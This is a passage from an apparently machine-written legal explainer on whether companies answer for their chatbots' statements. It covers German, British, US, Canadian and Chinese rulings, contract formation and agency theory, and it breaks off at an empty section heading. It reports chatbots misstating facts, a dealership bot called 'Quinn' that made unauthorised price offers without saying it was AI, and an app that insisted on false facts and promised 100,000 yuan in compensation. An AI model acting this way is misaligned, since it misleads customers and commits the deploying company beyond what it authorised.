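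This alternative reasoning is also useful outside consumer law. *Moffatt* left open whether a company is careless when a language model invents an answer that contradicts correct information. The Hamm court would have found the company careless if the question was predictable and the precaution was easy to take. For the coat shop, "How long do I have to return this?" is as predictable as a question about a doctor's qualifications. A careful shop would have a better defence if the chatbot gave a false answer to a less predictable question, such as one about the dye in the coat's lining, at least against a claim that depends on negligence.

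Aesthetify finally argued that the answers could not have influenced anyone, because consumers know that AI makes mistakes and would look at the doctor's profile on the website, which was accurate. The court found no general experience to support this. It said that many consumers place particular trust in a computer's answer because they see machines as less prone to error than people. The judges cited no survey or experiment for that claim, and it may become less true as people get used to chatbots. The court made a stronger point when it observed that Aesthetify would hardly have chosen the bot to communicate with customers if they really distrusted it. A company that invites patients to ask a bot about its doctors, and has the bot offer an appointment after each answer, cannot easily claim that nobody would act on those answers.

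### What the court ordered, and whether it is final

The court prohibited Aesthetify from describing its directors by any of the three titles. It threatened a fine of up to €250,000, or custody for the directors, for each culpable breach of the order. The company also had to pay the €260 plus interest, and the costs of the case. It paid no fine for the original answers, and the judgment mentions no patient who booked because of them.

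The company had repaired the bot but still received the order. German law presumes that a company that commits one breach will repeat it, and normally only a signed declaration backed by a penalty removes that presumption. Signing would have cost little in April 2025, but any company that runs a language model risks owing the penalty if its bot makes the claim again. The keyword filter greatly reduced that risk for a single word, but a filter would be much harder to write for a promise such as "our bot will not misstate the returns policy", which a model can break in many phrasings.

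DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) has a headline saying that the Hamm court held the doctors liable, but the defendant was their company. The firm also suggests that the German and Canadian decisions may point to a trend towards holding companies "strictly liable" for what their bots say. That term fits the Hamm order, which did not depend on fault. It does not fit compensation, which Verbraucherzentrale NRW did not seek and for which German law requires fault.

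Cases of this kind begin in a higher regional court, so the only appeal is to the Federal Court of Justice. The Hamm judges allowed an appeal because the case raised new questions about responsibility for a chatbot's false statements. CMS listed the judgment as not final in June 2026, and DLA Piper wrote that month that the case "remains on appeal", but it is unclear whether Aesthetify filed an appeal or only had permission to. It had one month to file after receiving the full written judgment, and under German rules that period ended by mid-November 2026 at the latest. The ruling is therefore either final or pending before the Federal Court. Other German courts are not bound in either case, though they would give much more weight to a Federal Court decision.

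Courts in other EU countries may reason the same way. The Hamm court noted that its reading fits the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, on which all member states base their rules. The directive's definition of a commercial practice covers any act, statement or advertising connected with selling to consumers.

### Google's search summaries

On 28 May 2026, sixteen days after the Hamm judgment, the Munich regional court (LG München I, 2026) reached a similar view of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that a language model writes above the search results. Two related publishing companies complained about the summaries shown for searches that combined the name of their online shop with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The summaries answered yes, and stated that the publishers lured customers into subscription traps and had links to certain other companies.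 None of the web pages that Google cited connected the publishers to those companies, and the page listed first did not mention the publishers.

Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, so it had to act only after someone told it of an obvious violation. German courts have given search engines this protection because nobody could check the whole web before listing it. The Munich judges refused to extend it to the summaries because Google's model had written new statements, which Google could compare with the pages they were based on. The judges also rejected the argument that users could click the links and check for themselves. They compared the summary with a newspaper's front page, whose publisher is liable for a false headline even if the article inside corrects it.

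The ruling is an interim injunction that protects the two companies' reputation, not the interests of consumers. It is also slightly more cautious than the Hamm ruling, which held Aesthetify responsible from the first false answer. The Munich court left open the possibility that Google might have to check a summary only after a complaint, because the publishers had already complained twice.

### The British regulator's guidance

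Britain's rules on unfair commercial practices, now in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, derive from the same EU directive. A misleading answer can breach them without any proof that a customer lost money. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide that a company has broken the rules, fine it up to 10% of turnover and order it to compensate customers without going to court first.

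In its March 2026 guidance, the CMA applies these rules to AI agents. It tells companies to test an agent before launch, monitor it afterwards and correct it quickly if it goes wrong, especially when it deals with many people or with vulnerable customers. Companies should also tell customers that they are dealing with AI if knowing this might affect their decisions.

One of the CMA's examples is an agent that handles refund requests. The business must give it several sets of rules that are easy to confuse. If the coat shop sells online, a customer who changes her mind generally has 14 days after delivery to cancel. If the coat is faulty, she normally has 30 days to reject it for a full refund, and weaker rights after that. The shop's own policy may be more generous than either, and may change at Christmas. The CMA wants someone with suitable experience to review the agent's conversations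 regularly and check that it applied the right time limit and refunded the right amount. If the agent sometimes overlooks an extended returns period, the shop should quickly change the prompts or the workflow.

Changing the prompt may not be enough. Aesthetify combined its new instruction with a filter that worked whatever the model wrote, which is safer. Regular review can also miss rare errors. If a bot misstates the policy in one conversation in 1,000, a reviewer who reads 300 randomly chosen conversations has only about a 26% chance of seeing a mistake. Raising that to 95% would take about 3,000 conversations. A shop will usually learn more by asking the bot the same few dozen questions about deadlines and refunds, in many different wordings, each time it changes the system.

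The guidance is unclear about what happens when a business does all this and the bot still misleads someone. In one passage the CMA warns that a business that doesn't train its agent properly "may break the law", which could suggest that proper training is a defence. But it also tells businesses that they are ultimately responsible if an agent does something illegal. The second passage fits the Act better. Good testing makes a misleading answer less likely, and would probably count in the company's favour when the CMA decides whether to open a case or how much to fine, but it does not make a misleading answer lawful. Taking all reasonable precautions is a defence to criminal charges under the Act, but the CMA's fines are civil.

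### Federal and state law in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer regulator, enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". It treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is important enough to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive or that anyone lost money. The clinic's three answers and a false returns period would very probably be deceptive under that test.

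The consequences would be milder in the United States than in Britain. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that the FTC could not obtain refunds for consumers through its power to seek injunctions. The commission has other ways to recover money, but they are narrower. A company whose first offence breaks no specific FTC rule can often expect an order to stop, and civil penalties only if it disobeys. The CFPB warned in its 2023 report that banks' chatbots must comply with federal consumer finance law and that a bank may be liable if its chatbot does not.

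States have their own consumer protection statutes, which their attorneys general enforce and under which customers can often sue. Utah was the first to address expressly whether a company can blame its AI for a violation. Under its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, in force since May 2024, a company accused of breaking a consumer law enforced by the state's Division of Consumer Protection may not defend itself on the ground that generative AI made the offending statement, carried out the offending act or contributed to the violation. California's AB 316 removes a similar defense in lawsuits over harm, while Utah's rule is aimed at consumer protection cases, which may not involve an injured customer.

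Utah's rule covers only systems that produce unscripted output, so it excludes bots that recite prepared answers. This makes little practical difference, because a company that wrote a false script cannot blame the software. The state's main consumer statute has a bigger limitation, because its list of deceptive acts refers to what a supplier does "knowingly or intentionally". The coat shop could not defend itself by saying that a language model had invented the 60 days, but it might argue that nobody at the shop knew the bot was giving that answer. If a court accepted this, the shop could escape liability for the first false answer, though it could hardly do so after customers had complained. The argument would not work under the FTC's test, which does not depend on what the company knew.

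### Few cases concern a company's own support bot

Regulators have brought very few cases over what a company's support bot told its customers. A consumer association, not a public authority, brought the Hamm case. DLA Piper found no similar decision in the United States as of June 2026. The closest American cases it found were claims that a chatbot had practised medicine or law without a licence. In November 2025, the CMA announced its first investigations under its new powers, into eight companies' online pricing and sales tactics.

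The best-known American actions are about false advertising of AI products. In September 2024 the FTC announced a case against DoNotPay, which had promoted its service as a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed like one. The company agreed to pay $193,000. The same month, the attorney general of Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which supplies AI software to hospitals, over its claims about how rarely the software made things up. In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI, which sold conversational AI to small businesses as a replacement for human sales and customer service staff, over its claims about what buyers could earn and its promises of refunds. In each case people at the company had made the statements, so the regulator did not have to decide whether a company is responsible for what its AI says.

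Advertising is also much easier to police than chatbot answers, because it is public and an investigator can read what every customer read. A chatbot's false answer may appear on one customer's screen and never again in the same words, and the only other copy is in the company's logs. The customer may not realise the answer was false, and if she does, a quick refund will often end the matter before any regulator hears of it. Verbraucherzentrale NRW avoided this problem because it based its case on three recorded answers to simple questions. Any regulator could collect similar evidence by asking support bots such questions itself.

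## Can a chatbot's agreement to a price or refund form a contract?

A chatbot's agreement can form a contract even if no employee knew of the conversation. American statutes expressly provide for this, and courts elsewhere can reach the same result under ordinary contract law. It is often harder to tell whether a particular conversation went far enough to make a contract, as in a June 2026 dispute over a used BMW in Toronto.

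A chatbot's agreement may not form a contract, because a contract needs two parties to agree. Suppose the coat shop's bot tells a customer she can have a £100 coat for £80, and she types "I'll take it". She has agreed to the price, but nobody at the shop has, and the manager would have refused if asked. The bot can't give the shop's agreement itself, because it is not a legal person.

### How the words look to the customer

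Courts in England, Canada and the United States generally apply an objective test. They ask whether a reasonable person in the customer's position would have believed that the company was agreeing, regardless of what either side privately thought. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), the seller of a farm insisted that he had been joking when he wrote an agreement to sell it for $50,000 on the back of a restaurant bill. The Supreme Court of Virginia enforced the sale because the buyer had good reason to take the document seriously.

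A business can make a contract through a machine without any attendant knowing that a customer has arrived. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), a case about an automatic car park, the English judge Lord Denning explained that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by holding the machine out as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by paying.

Unlike a ticket machine, which charges a price its owner chose, a chatbot may give a price that nobody chose. In a 2012 case about an airline's automated booking system, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a declaration sent through such a system comes from whoever uses the system to send it. Its meaning depends on how a human recipient could reasonably understand it, not on how the computer would process it. Under that approach, the coat buyer can rely on the £80 in the bot's message, even if the shop has a different price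 on file.

A reasonable customer also takes account of the context. If a clear notice beside the chat window states that only the checkout can confirm a price, she should treat the £80 as provisional. If the bot sends her a payment link for £80, the shop will struggle to argue that it was still discussing the price. A customer who knows that the £80 is a mistake can't rely on how the message would have looked to someone who didn't know.

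### The American statutes

The main American rules are in the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, a body that drafts statutes for states to adopt. The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the Act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts or responds without human review. Such a program is a tool, not an agent in the sense of agency law.

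Under Section 14, which is state law in Massachusetts (Massachusetts Legislature, *Section 14*), two electronic agents can form a contract with each other "even if no individual was aware of" what they did or of the resulting terms. An electronic agent and a person can also form one. The section gives the example of a person who freely does something that she knows, or should know, will make the machine complete the transaction. Clicking "I agree" is the standard case. Typing "I'll take it" to a bot that can place orders fits the example just as well. Typing it to a bot that can only answer questions fits less well, but the section does not limit contracts to cases like its example.

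The commissioners explain in their official comments that a contract can form without human intent at the moment of contracting, because the intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". This reasoning fits a bookshop's website easily, since somebody entered every price. A company using a language model could object that its programming expressed the opposite intention, because it had instructed the bot never to offer discounts. That objection is weak when the customer could not see the instructions. She saw a bot that the company had chosen to put in front of her, and the commissioners rely on the machine's use as well as its programming.

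The Act assumes that an electronic agent works within preset programming. According to the comments, however, artificial intelligence might one day produce agents that act autonomously, and courts could then read the definition to account for them. Under Section 9, a person's acts include those of the person's electronic agent, so a purchase order from a computer that reorders stock automatically is attributed to the business that uses the computer.

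The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule for interstate and foreign commerce, and this rule also applies in New York. A court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. The court must find the rule of attribution in other law, such as section 9.

These statutes remove only the objection that no human agreed. State contract law still determines whether a message was an offer, whether the customer accepted it and whether a mistake lets a party cancel the contract. It may also require a signed document. In most American states, for example, a sale of goods for $500 or more is generally unenforceable unless the party resisting enforcement has signed a written record of it. A chat transcript can count as writing under the Act, and the commissioners treat a company's name on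 an automatic purchase order as an electronic signature. A bot that signs its messages with the company's name may therefore satisfy the requirement, although the company could argue that it never meant the name as a signature.

### Who can undo an error

Section 10 of the Act lets individuals undo some mistakes they make when dealing with a machine. Suppose a customer in Massachusetts wants one coat but types "11", and the bot immediately orders eleven. She can cancel the order if the bot gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must also tell the shop promptly that she did not mean to be bound, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the coats, and not have used or benefited from them. The shop can't remove this right in its terms and conditions.

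The shop can prevent such disputes with a confirmation step. If the bot had replied "That's eleven coats. Shall I order them?" and the customer had said yes, she would have lost the special right and had to rely on the general law of mistake.

A company has no matching right when its bot makes the error. If the bot quotes £8 when the price file says £80, the commissioners call it a system error, governed by the parties' contract and the law of mistake. An exception applies if both sides agreed to use a procedure for detecting errors and only one followed it, but shoppers rarely agree to such procedures. Otherwise, the company must usually prove a unilateral mistake, which is difficult unless the customer knew or should have known of the error.

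This difference is reasonable. A customer who mistypes an order may be unable to reach a person before the parcel leaves, while the company designs the conversation and can add a check wherever an error would be expensive. The commissioners say they wanted to give companies a reason to add such checks. Their reasoning applies to language models at least as well as to the order forms of 1999, because a company that knows its bot sometimes generates false figures can compare every price with its records before the customer sees it.

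### The international model law

The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (UNCITRAL, 2024) is a template for national statutes drafted by the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law. It explicitly covers systems that can give different outputs for the same input, as most language models can. Article 5 prevents a court from refusing to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed what the system did.

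Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing a system's actions, perhaps in the rules of an online marketplace, that procedure applies. Otherwise, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". A court may not refuse to attribute an action to that person just because the result was unexpected.

The guide that UNCITRAL (2025) published with the model law includes interactive chatbots among the tools it addresses. A court identifies the user by looking for the person with the strongest link to the action. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from what it did. If the coat shop rents its bot from a supplier, all three will normally point wholly or mainly to the shop. The shop's state of mind is irrelevant at this stage, including whether it knew about the conversation. The shop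 may still have a claim against the supplier under other law.

Article 7 only attributes the £80 message to the shop. Ordinary contract law then determines whether the message was an offer and whether it binds the shop. The drafters considered a rule on how to establish what a company intended or knew when its system acted alone, but left the question to judges because national rules differ so much. Article 8, which is optional, deals with customers who knew or should have known that the result was unexpected.

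Apparently no country has adopted the model law. The table of adoptions that UNCITRAL (2026) updated on 1 September 2026 has no column for it. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* reports that in September 2025 the Commonwealth adopted a model law on digital trade, meant to help its members enact UNCITRAL's newer texts, including this one. The Commonwealth's law is also a template, so it binds nobody until a member state enacts it.

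Many countries already have older rules on automated contracts, so the lack of adoptions of the newer model law matters less than it might seem. All Canadian provinces and territories have legislation based on UNCITRAL's first model law on electronic commerce, from 1996, according to Slaw. Ontario's Electronic Commerce Act provides that an electronic agent and an individual can form a contract. The newer model law mainly adds an express answer to companies that say they did not expect what their system did. Courts without such a rule may disagree about whether to attribute a chatbot's statements to the company. A court in Hangzhou, China, refused to treat a chatbot's promise of compensation as a promise by the company behind it.

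### BMW Toronto's "Quinn"

Zack Giacomelli bought a used 2021 BMW X3 from the dealership BMW Toronto in 2023. When the car needed expensive repairs, he asked through the dealership's website whether it would buy the car back. He then received text messages from "Quinn from BMW Toronto", which never identified itself as AI, according to Carscoops. Quinn offered him $27,162.79 (all sums in this case are in Canadian dollars), the amount he still owed on his car loan, so he would have "no money owing, and no cash back".

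Giacomelli asked for more. The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot* puts his figure at $28,000, quoting the texts he shared with CBC News and showing a screenshot of some of them. Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* puts it at $28,500. The difference does not change the legal position, because both figures are above Quinn's offer. Quinn replied that the amount "sounds reasonable" and suggested that he come in to "lock in today at 3:30".

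Moments later, a sales consultant phoned to withdraw the offer, saying that Quinn was a chatbot and had made an error, and that the dealership would pay only about $20,000. The dealership reinstated the $27,162.79 offer after CBC News contacted it, and Giacomelli accepted at once.

The sales manager, Scott Shadbolt, told CBC that a staff member's miscommunication had led Quinn to treat the loan balance as the price the dealership would pay, as Edelstein (2026) recounts in *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3*. (The headline figure is in US dollars.) Quinn was supposed only to pass on offers that people had made. Shadbolt said that from then on staff would present all such offers themselves, and that the dealership would make clear when customers were dealing with AI.

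### Did the texts make a contract?

The first text was probably an offer, because it specified a price for one particular car and what would happen to the loan. The car was already at the dealership for repairs, so the dealership could hardly say it still needed to see the car. Todd Phillips also describes the text as a firm offer in *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026), a trade editorial in Canadian Auto Dealer.

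Under the objective test, it makes no difference that Quinn had confused two numbers. A dealer that wants to take over a car and pay off the loan on it could easily choose the loan balance as its price, though a suspicious customer might have wondered why the two matched to the cent. The price was about 36% more than the dealership later said it would pay, which is generous but not absurd.

UCDA's *Is an AI Chatbot an OMVIC Salesperson?*, published by a car dealers' association in Ontario, argues that no contract arose. Giacomelli responded to the offer of $27,162.79 with a counter-offer, which in law rejects the original offer and proposes new terms, and the dealership withdrew before he accepted anything. The association is right about the original offer. In *Hyde v Wrench*, an English case from 1840, a seller offered a farm for £1,000 and the buyer offered £950. When the seller refused,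 the buyer tried to accept the original offer, and the court held that it was too late.

Jalopnik assumes that Giacomelli still had the first offer "to fall back on", at least until the telephone call. He probably lost it when he named his own price, unless Quinn renewed it. If he had merely asked whether the dealership could go any higher, the offer would normally have stayed open, because asking a question does not reject an offer. Few people texting a car dealer know that the two replies have different effects.

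However, a counter-offer is itself an offer, which Quinn could have accepted, and the association does not discuss Quinn's reply. Edelstein reports that a lawyer consulted by CBC thought Giacomelli could reasonably believe they had an agreement, because the bot had arranged a meeting to "lock it in". If that is right, the parties made a contract at $28,000, not $27,162.79, and the sales consultant's call came too late to revoke the offer. The dealership would then have breached the contract, and even the sum it eventually honoured would have been $837.21 too low.

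Whether there was a contract depends largely on two phrases. "Sounds reasonable" can be a casual yes or a comment on a figure that somebody else still has to approve. "Lock in" could mean that only the paperwork remained or that the price was not yet fixed. Jalopnik adds that Quinn said "the team" would consider the amount. If so, a reasonable customer would have expected to hear back from the team, which makes the case for a contract much weaker. The case was harder than the association makes it look, but the dealership probably had the better argument even if Quinn never mentioned the team, since people who sell a car for $28,000 usually expect to sign something before the deal is final.

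The association's other points are less convincing. It notes that Quinn was not registered with OMVIC, Ontario's car sales regulator, as a human salesperson must be. It also says that Ontario law required a written and signed contract, but it does not identify the rule. A court might be reluctant to let a dealer escape a bargain because of its own failure to follow rules that protect customers. If the association means that a chatbot cannot make a contract at all, Ontario's Electronic Commerce Act contradicts that. Shadbolt's statement that Quinn was not meant to negotiate raises a question of authority, and it would matter there that nobody had told Giacomelli about the restriction.

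The Autopian and Jalopnik cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as a sign that Canadian law favored Giacomelli. The case would have helped him show that the dealership was responsible for Quinn's words, but it did not decide whether a bot can make or accept an offer.

Giacomelli would have gained little from a claim like Moffatt's. The dealership corrected the error within moments, and there is no report that he had spent money or turned down another buyer by then, so he lost almost nothing by relying on it. In contract, he could have claimed the profit he had been promised, which was $8,000 at the counter-offer price if the car was worth $20,000. A company can therefore limit claims for false statements by correcting its bot's errors quickly, but this does not undo a contract that already exists.

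No court considered any of this, because the dealership gave in after reporters asked questions. The outcome reflects the dealership's concern about bad publicity and has no legal authority.

### Promises about an existing contract

Quinn was negotiating a new contract. Support bots more often deal with people who have already bought something, and the bots' promises change an existing contract by reducing a price, extending a deadline or waiving a fee. Attribution works the same way. The model law expressly covers changes to a contract and its termination, and the American definition of an automated transaction includes performance of an existing contract. The difference is that the customer may give nothing in return for the new promise.

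English law usually requires consideration for a change to a contract, as it does for a new one. The coat shop's day-40 promise of £100 meets this requirement because the customer returns the coat. Suppose instead that she keeps the coat but complains that it is now cheaper elsewhere, and the bot promises her £20. She has given the shop nothing in return, so an English court would probably not enforce the promise, even if the bot made it clearly and she reasonably believed it.

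The doctrine of promissory estoppel softens this rule. It can hold a company to a promise not to enforce its rights if the customer has relied on the promise and breaking it would be unfair. If the bot tells a customer who pays in instalments that she may skip her March payment, and she spends the money on something else, the shop could not fairly charge her a late fee for March. In England the doctrine works only as a defence, so she could not use it to sue for the £20.

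The result may differ elsewhere. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the model for most American sales law, an agreement to change a contract for the sale of goods needs no consideration, but both sides must act in good faith. American courts also sometimes allow customers to sue on promises they relied on. In *Rosas v. Toca* (2018), the Court of Appeal for British Columbia held that parties can vary a contract without fresh consideration unless there was duress or similar unfairness, so the same £20 message could bind a shop in Vancouver but not one in London.

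Companies sometimes try to prevent such changes by including a term that only a signed document can change the contract. The UK Supreme Court upheld such a term between two businesses in *Rock Advertising v MWB* (2018). To bind a consumer in Britain, the term would also have to pass the fairness test in the Consumer Rights Act. Under the US Uniform Commercial Code, such a term on the seller's own form binds a consumer only if the consumer signs it separately. In either country, a judge would have little sympathy for a company that invites customers to settle problems through its chatbot and then relies on small print to disown the settlement.

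The shop can rely on lack of consideration only until it pays. If the bot has already sent the £20, the shop can't recover the money merely because the customer gave nothing in return, since a completed gift is valid.

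## Is a chatbot legally an agent with authority, or a tool?

A chatbot is legally a tool, because under ordinary agency rules only a person can be an agent. Many lawyers still borrow ideas from agency law to decide which of a bot's promises a company must honour. For an ordinary support bot, treating it as a tool and applying agency ideas usually lead to the same answer. The Hangzhou Internet Court in China found that a general-purpose AI app's promise to pay a user 100,000 yuan was not binding under either approach.

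### Two ways to attribute a bot's words

On the tool account, a chatbot is like a letter or a ticket machine. Its message is the company's own, so a court can go straight to the usual contract law questions, such as how a reasonable customer would have understood the message and whether she knew it was a mistake. Article 7 of the UNCITRAL model law takes this approach.

On the agency account, a chatbot is like a shop assistant. The shop is the principal, the bot is its agent, and the customer is a third party. The shop must honour the bot's promise only if the bot had actual or apparent authority to make it.

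Actual authority covers what the principal told the agent to do and whatever the agent could reasonably take those instructions to include. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, give the example of an assistant whose boss says at 3 p.m. that an urgent document must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for a courier when the postal service would have charged $75. The boss never mentioned a price, but the assistant could reasonably believe the instruction covered the expensive option. A bot told to "settle small complaints generously" might similarly have authority to waive a £5 delivery charge.

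A bot's instructions are in its prompt and in the settings of the software around it. Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, equates actual authority with these scripts and protocols. The prompt and the settings may conflict, for example if the prompt limits discounts to 10% but the function that issues coupons accepts any figure. The function's settings should not determine the bot's authority, just as having a key to the till does not give an employee permission to empty it. Similarly, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) write in *Law at the Speed of AI* that technical protocols can show that a program had permission to use a system, but not whether anyone validly gave it legal authority.

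Apparent authority depends on what the principal has led outsiders to believe. Hinojosa argues that a support bot has apparent authority because the company puts its branding on the bot and gives it an official customer-service role, and because customers cannot check which promises the company has approved. On this view, a court need not treat the bot as a legal person.

Hinojosa also says that companies should not be able to escape liability through boilerplate disclaimers. That is sensible for disclaimers buried in a website's terms. But apparent authority requires the customer's belief to be reasonable, and a clear notice beside the chat window would affect whether it is.

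### Why software does not qualify as an agent

The standard American definition of agency comes from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's summary of the law. One person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other person consents. A chatbot is not a person and cannot consent. The Restatement's commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction in ways nobody anticipated. An English judge took a similar view in a 2007 tax case about insurance software, reasoning that only a person with a mind can be an agent.

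Agents also owe their principals duties, such as loyalty. A shop assistant who takes a bribe to give a friend a discount breaks that duty, and the shop can sue. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an AI agent "can owe nothing", so the law has to place the duty on someone else, such as the deployer.

A software company can be an agent because it is a legal person. Blycha and colleagues cite *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California in 2024 allowed a claim that Workday itself, rather than its software for screening job applicants, had acted as an agent of the employers that used the software.

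A customer cannot sue a chatbot for making an unauthorised promise, because it is not a legal person. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a human agent who has permission to spend $100, spends $150 and may have to cover the extra $50. A customer who relies on a clerk's unauthorised promise may likewise have a claim against the clerk, though clerks rarely have much money. If a court used agency law to release a company because its bot lacked authority, it would apply the limits on a principal's liability without the remedy against the agent that normally accompanies them.

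### What scholars borrow from agency law

Samir Chopra and Laurence White made the best-known case for the agency account in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). They argued that courts could treat programs as agents when they make contracts, even if the programs are not legal persons. Their main objection to the tool account was that it makes a company answer for everything its software does, however erratic. Under the agency account, the company would have to honour only deals within the program's authority, which would come from the company's instructions or its conduct towards outsiders.

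Contract law already has a limit, however, because a shop can rely on unilateral mistake without a court asking whether the bot had authority. Matthew Oliver uses this doctrine in his 2021 article on contracting by AI, whose title states that algorithms "are not agents". Chopra and White's objection is strongest against a version of the tool account that ignores mistake, and courts have no reason to adopt that version.

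Shawn Bayern's *Autonomous Organizations* (2021) argues that American company law already lets people set up a company whose governing agreement puts software in control. The company is a legal person, so it could serve as an agent even though the software could not. Whether courts would accept such a company is uncertain, and ordinary support bots do not control companies of this kind.

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) uses agency law and the economics of delegation to identify what can go wrong between a user and an AI agent. The agent may know things the user does not, may interpret a vague instruction too broadly, or may serve someone else's interests. For example, a user might tell an agent to make $1 million on a retail platform from an investment of $100,000, without saying which methods are forbidden. Employers handle such problems with human staff by offering incentives, monitoring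 work and punishing misconduct. Kolt doubts these methods will work well on software that acts very quickly, at great scale and for reasons that people cannot easily interpret.

Desai and Riedl agree that agency law is useful only as an analogy, but object that Kolt concentrates on harm to the principal and neglects outsiders. This matters for support bots because the customer is the outsider. Desai and Riedl explain that if principals could freely disown their agents, they would keep the profitable contracts and reject the bad ones, and outsiders would soon stop relying on agents. Customers would likewise stop relying on a shop's bot if the shop could keep its full-price sales and cancel any sale at a discount it disliked. This is the strongest reason to borrow the idea of apparent authority, and it applies whether or not the bot is strictly an agent.

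Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) address legal rules that depend on intent. Since AI programs have no intentions, a company might escape such rules by using a program in place of an employee. Ayres and Balkin propose that courts either ascribe intentions to the program or judge its behaviour by an objective standard, and hold the people and companies behind it responsible. Desai and Riedl worry that talking about software this way will encourage people to see it as a legal person, which companies could then blame for their own failures. They acknowledge that Ayres and Balkin also end up asking who should be responsible for using AI. The two pairs disagree mostly about how to describe the software, since neither wants to hold the bot itself responsible.

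### A bot with a secret 10% limit

Suppose the coat shop instructs its bot never to discount by more than 10% but does not tell customers. The bot offers a £100 coat for £70, a customer accepts, and the manager refuses to sell it for less than £90.

If the chatbot is a tool, the shop itself offered the coat for £70. The shop's instruction to the bot doesn't affect the customer, because she wasn't told about it. She can hold the shop to the price unless she knew, or should have known, that it was a mistake, and 30% is an ordinary discount in a sale.

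If the bot is an agent, it had no actual authority to offer a discount above 10%. But the shop had put it on its website to discuss prices and had kept the limit secret, so a reasonable customer would believe the bot could offer 30%. The bot therefore had apparent authority, and again the shop must sell the coat for £70.

The accounts also give the same result if the shop displays a notice beside the chat window saying that the bot can offer at most 10% off. A customer who has read the notice loses on the agent account because she can't reasonably believe that the bot has authority to offer 30%, and on the tool account because she should realise that the £70 price is an error.

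The agent and tool views lead to different results when the only evidence of the bot's authority is the bot's own statement. Suppose a shop presents its bot only as a way to track parcels, and the bot tells a customer, "I'm authorised to give you 30% off any coat." Under agency law, apparent authority must come from the principal's words or conduct, and an agent generally can't create it by claiming to have it. A delivery driver who made the same claim would not bind the shop. The shop has done nothing to suggest that its parcel bot sets prices, so the shop would probably win.

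If the bot is a tool, its assurance about what it can do is the shop's own statement. The shop could still argue that no reasonable customer would expect a discount from a parcel tracker, but it would have to explain why the customer shouldn't have believed that assurance. This seems fairer than the result under agency law, because the shop chose the bot, configured it and could have stopped it from discussing prices, whereas the driver makes his own decisions and may have lied.

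The accounts may also lead to different results if the customer sends her own AI agent to buy the coat. Apparent authority depends on what the outsider believed, but no person on the customer's side may have known about the offer when her agent accepted it. A court could ask what she would have believed if she had seen the offer, but that stretches the doctrine. The tool account attributes each program's messages to the person using it, and the American statutes already allow two programs to make a contract without anyone watching.

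The two accounts also differ in what each side has to prove. If the chatbot is an agent, a customer who relies on its authority generally has to prove that it had that authority. If it is a tool, she need only show that the message came from the shop's bot and amounted to an offer, and the shop must then prove that she knew or should have known of the mistake. Few people would go to court over a £20 discount, but the burden of proof could influence which side gives way.

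### The promise of 100,000 yuan

The Hangzhou case concerned a general-purpose app that answers questions and writes text. The defendant had both developed the underlying language model and deployed the app. The fullest account is Song and Wu's (2026) *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*, an article in People's Court Daily.

A man named Liang registered for the app in March 2025 after accepting its user agreement. On 29 June he asked it about applying to a university, and it gave him false information about one of the university's campuses. When he said this was wrong, the app repeated that the campus existed. According to City News Service, it then promised, "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan" (about $14,400). It also suggested that Liang sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. It acknowledged the error only after he gave it information from the university's official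 website.

Liang did sue in that court, but for 9,999 yuan. He argued that the false information had misled him and that the app had promised compensation. The court rejected both arguments, and neither side appealed. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, dates the ruling to January 2026, but it must be older. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, reports that the court announced on 29 December 2025 that the ruling had taken effect.

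Under Chinese law, a promise binds a company only if it is the company's "expression of intent", a statement intended to create legal rights or duties. The court held that an AI system cannot make such a statement because it is not a legal person. For the same reason, the system could not act as the developer's agent or representative, or even as a messenger delivering the developer's own promise.

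The judges then considered whether the developer had made the promise itself, and found that it had not used the model as a tool to set or convey any such intention. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* describes this as a finding that the developer had not authorised the system to express intent on its behalf. There was also no evidence that the developer had ever indicated to outsiders that it would be bound by the model's output. The court held that ordinary social expectations and business practice did not entitle Liang to rely on a randomly generated promise.

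The last finding is easy to accept because few people would expect a software company to pay 100,000 yuan for one wrong answer just because its app promised to during an argument. Sixth Tone mentions a security guard in China whom another AI system had offered 100,000 yuan for the rights to his poetry, with a date for signing the contract, but no deal followed. Such offers are not credible, but a user who does not know how language models work may still believe them.

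### Why the false information did not lead to compensation

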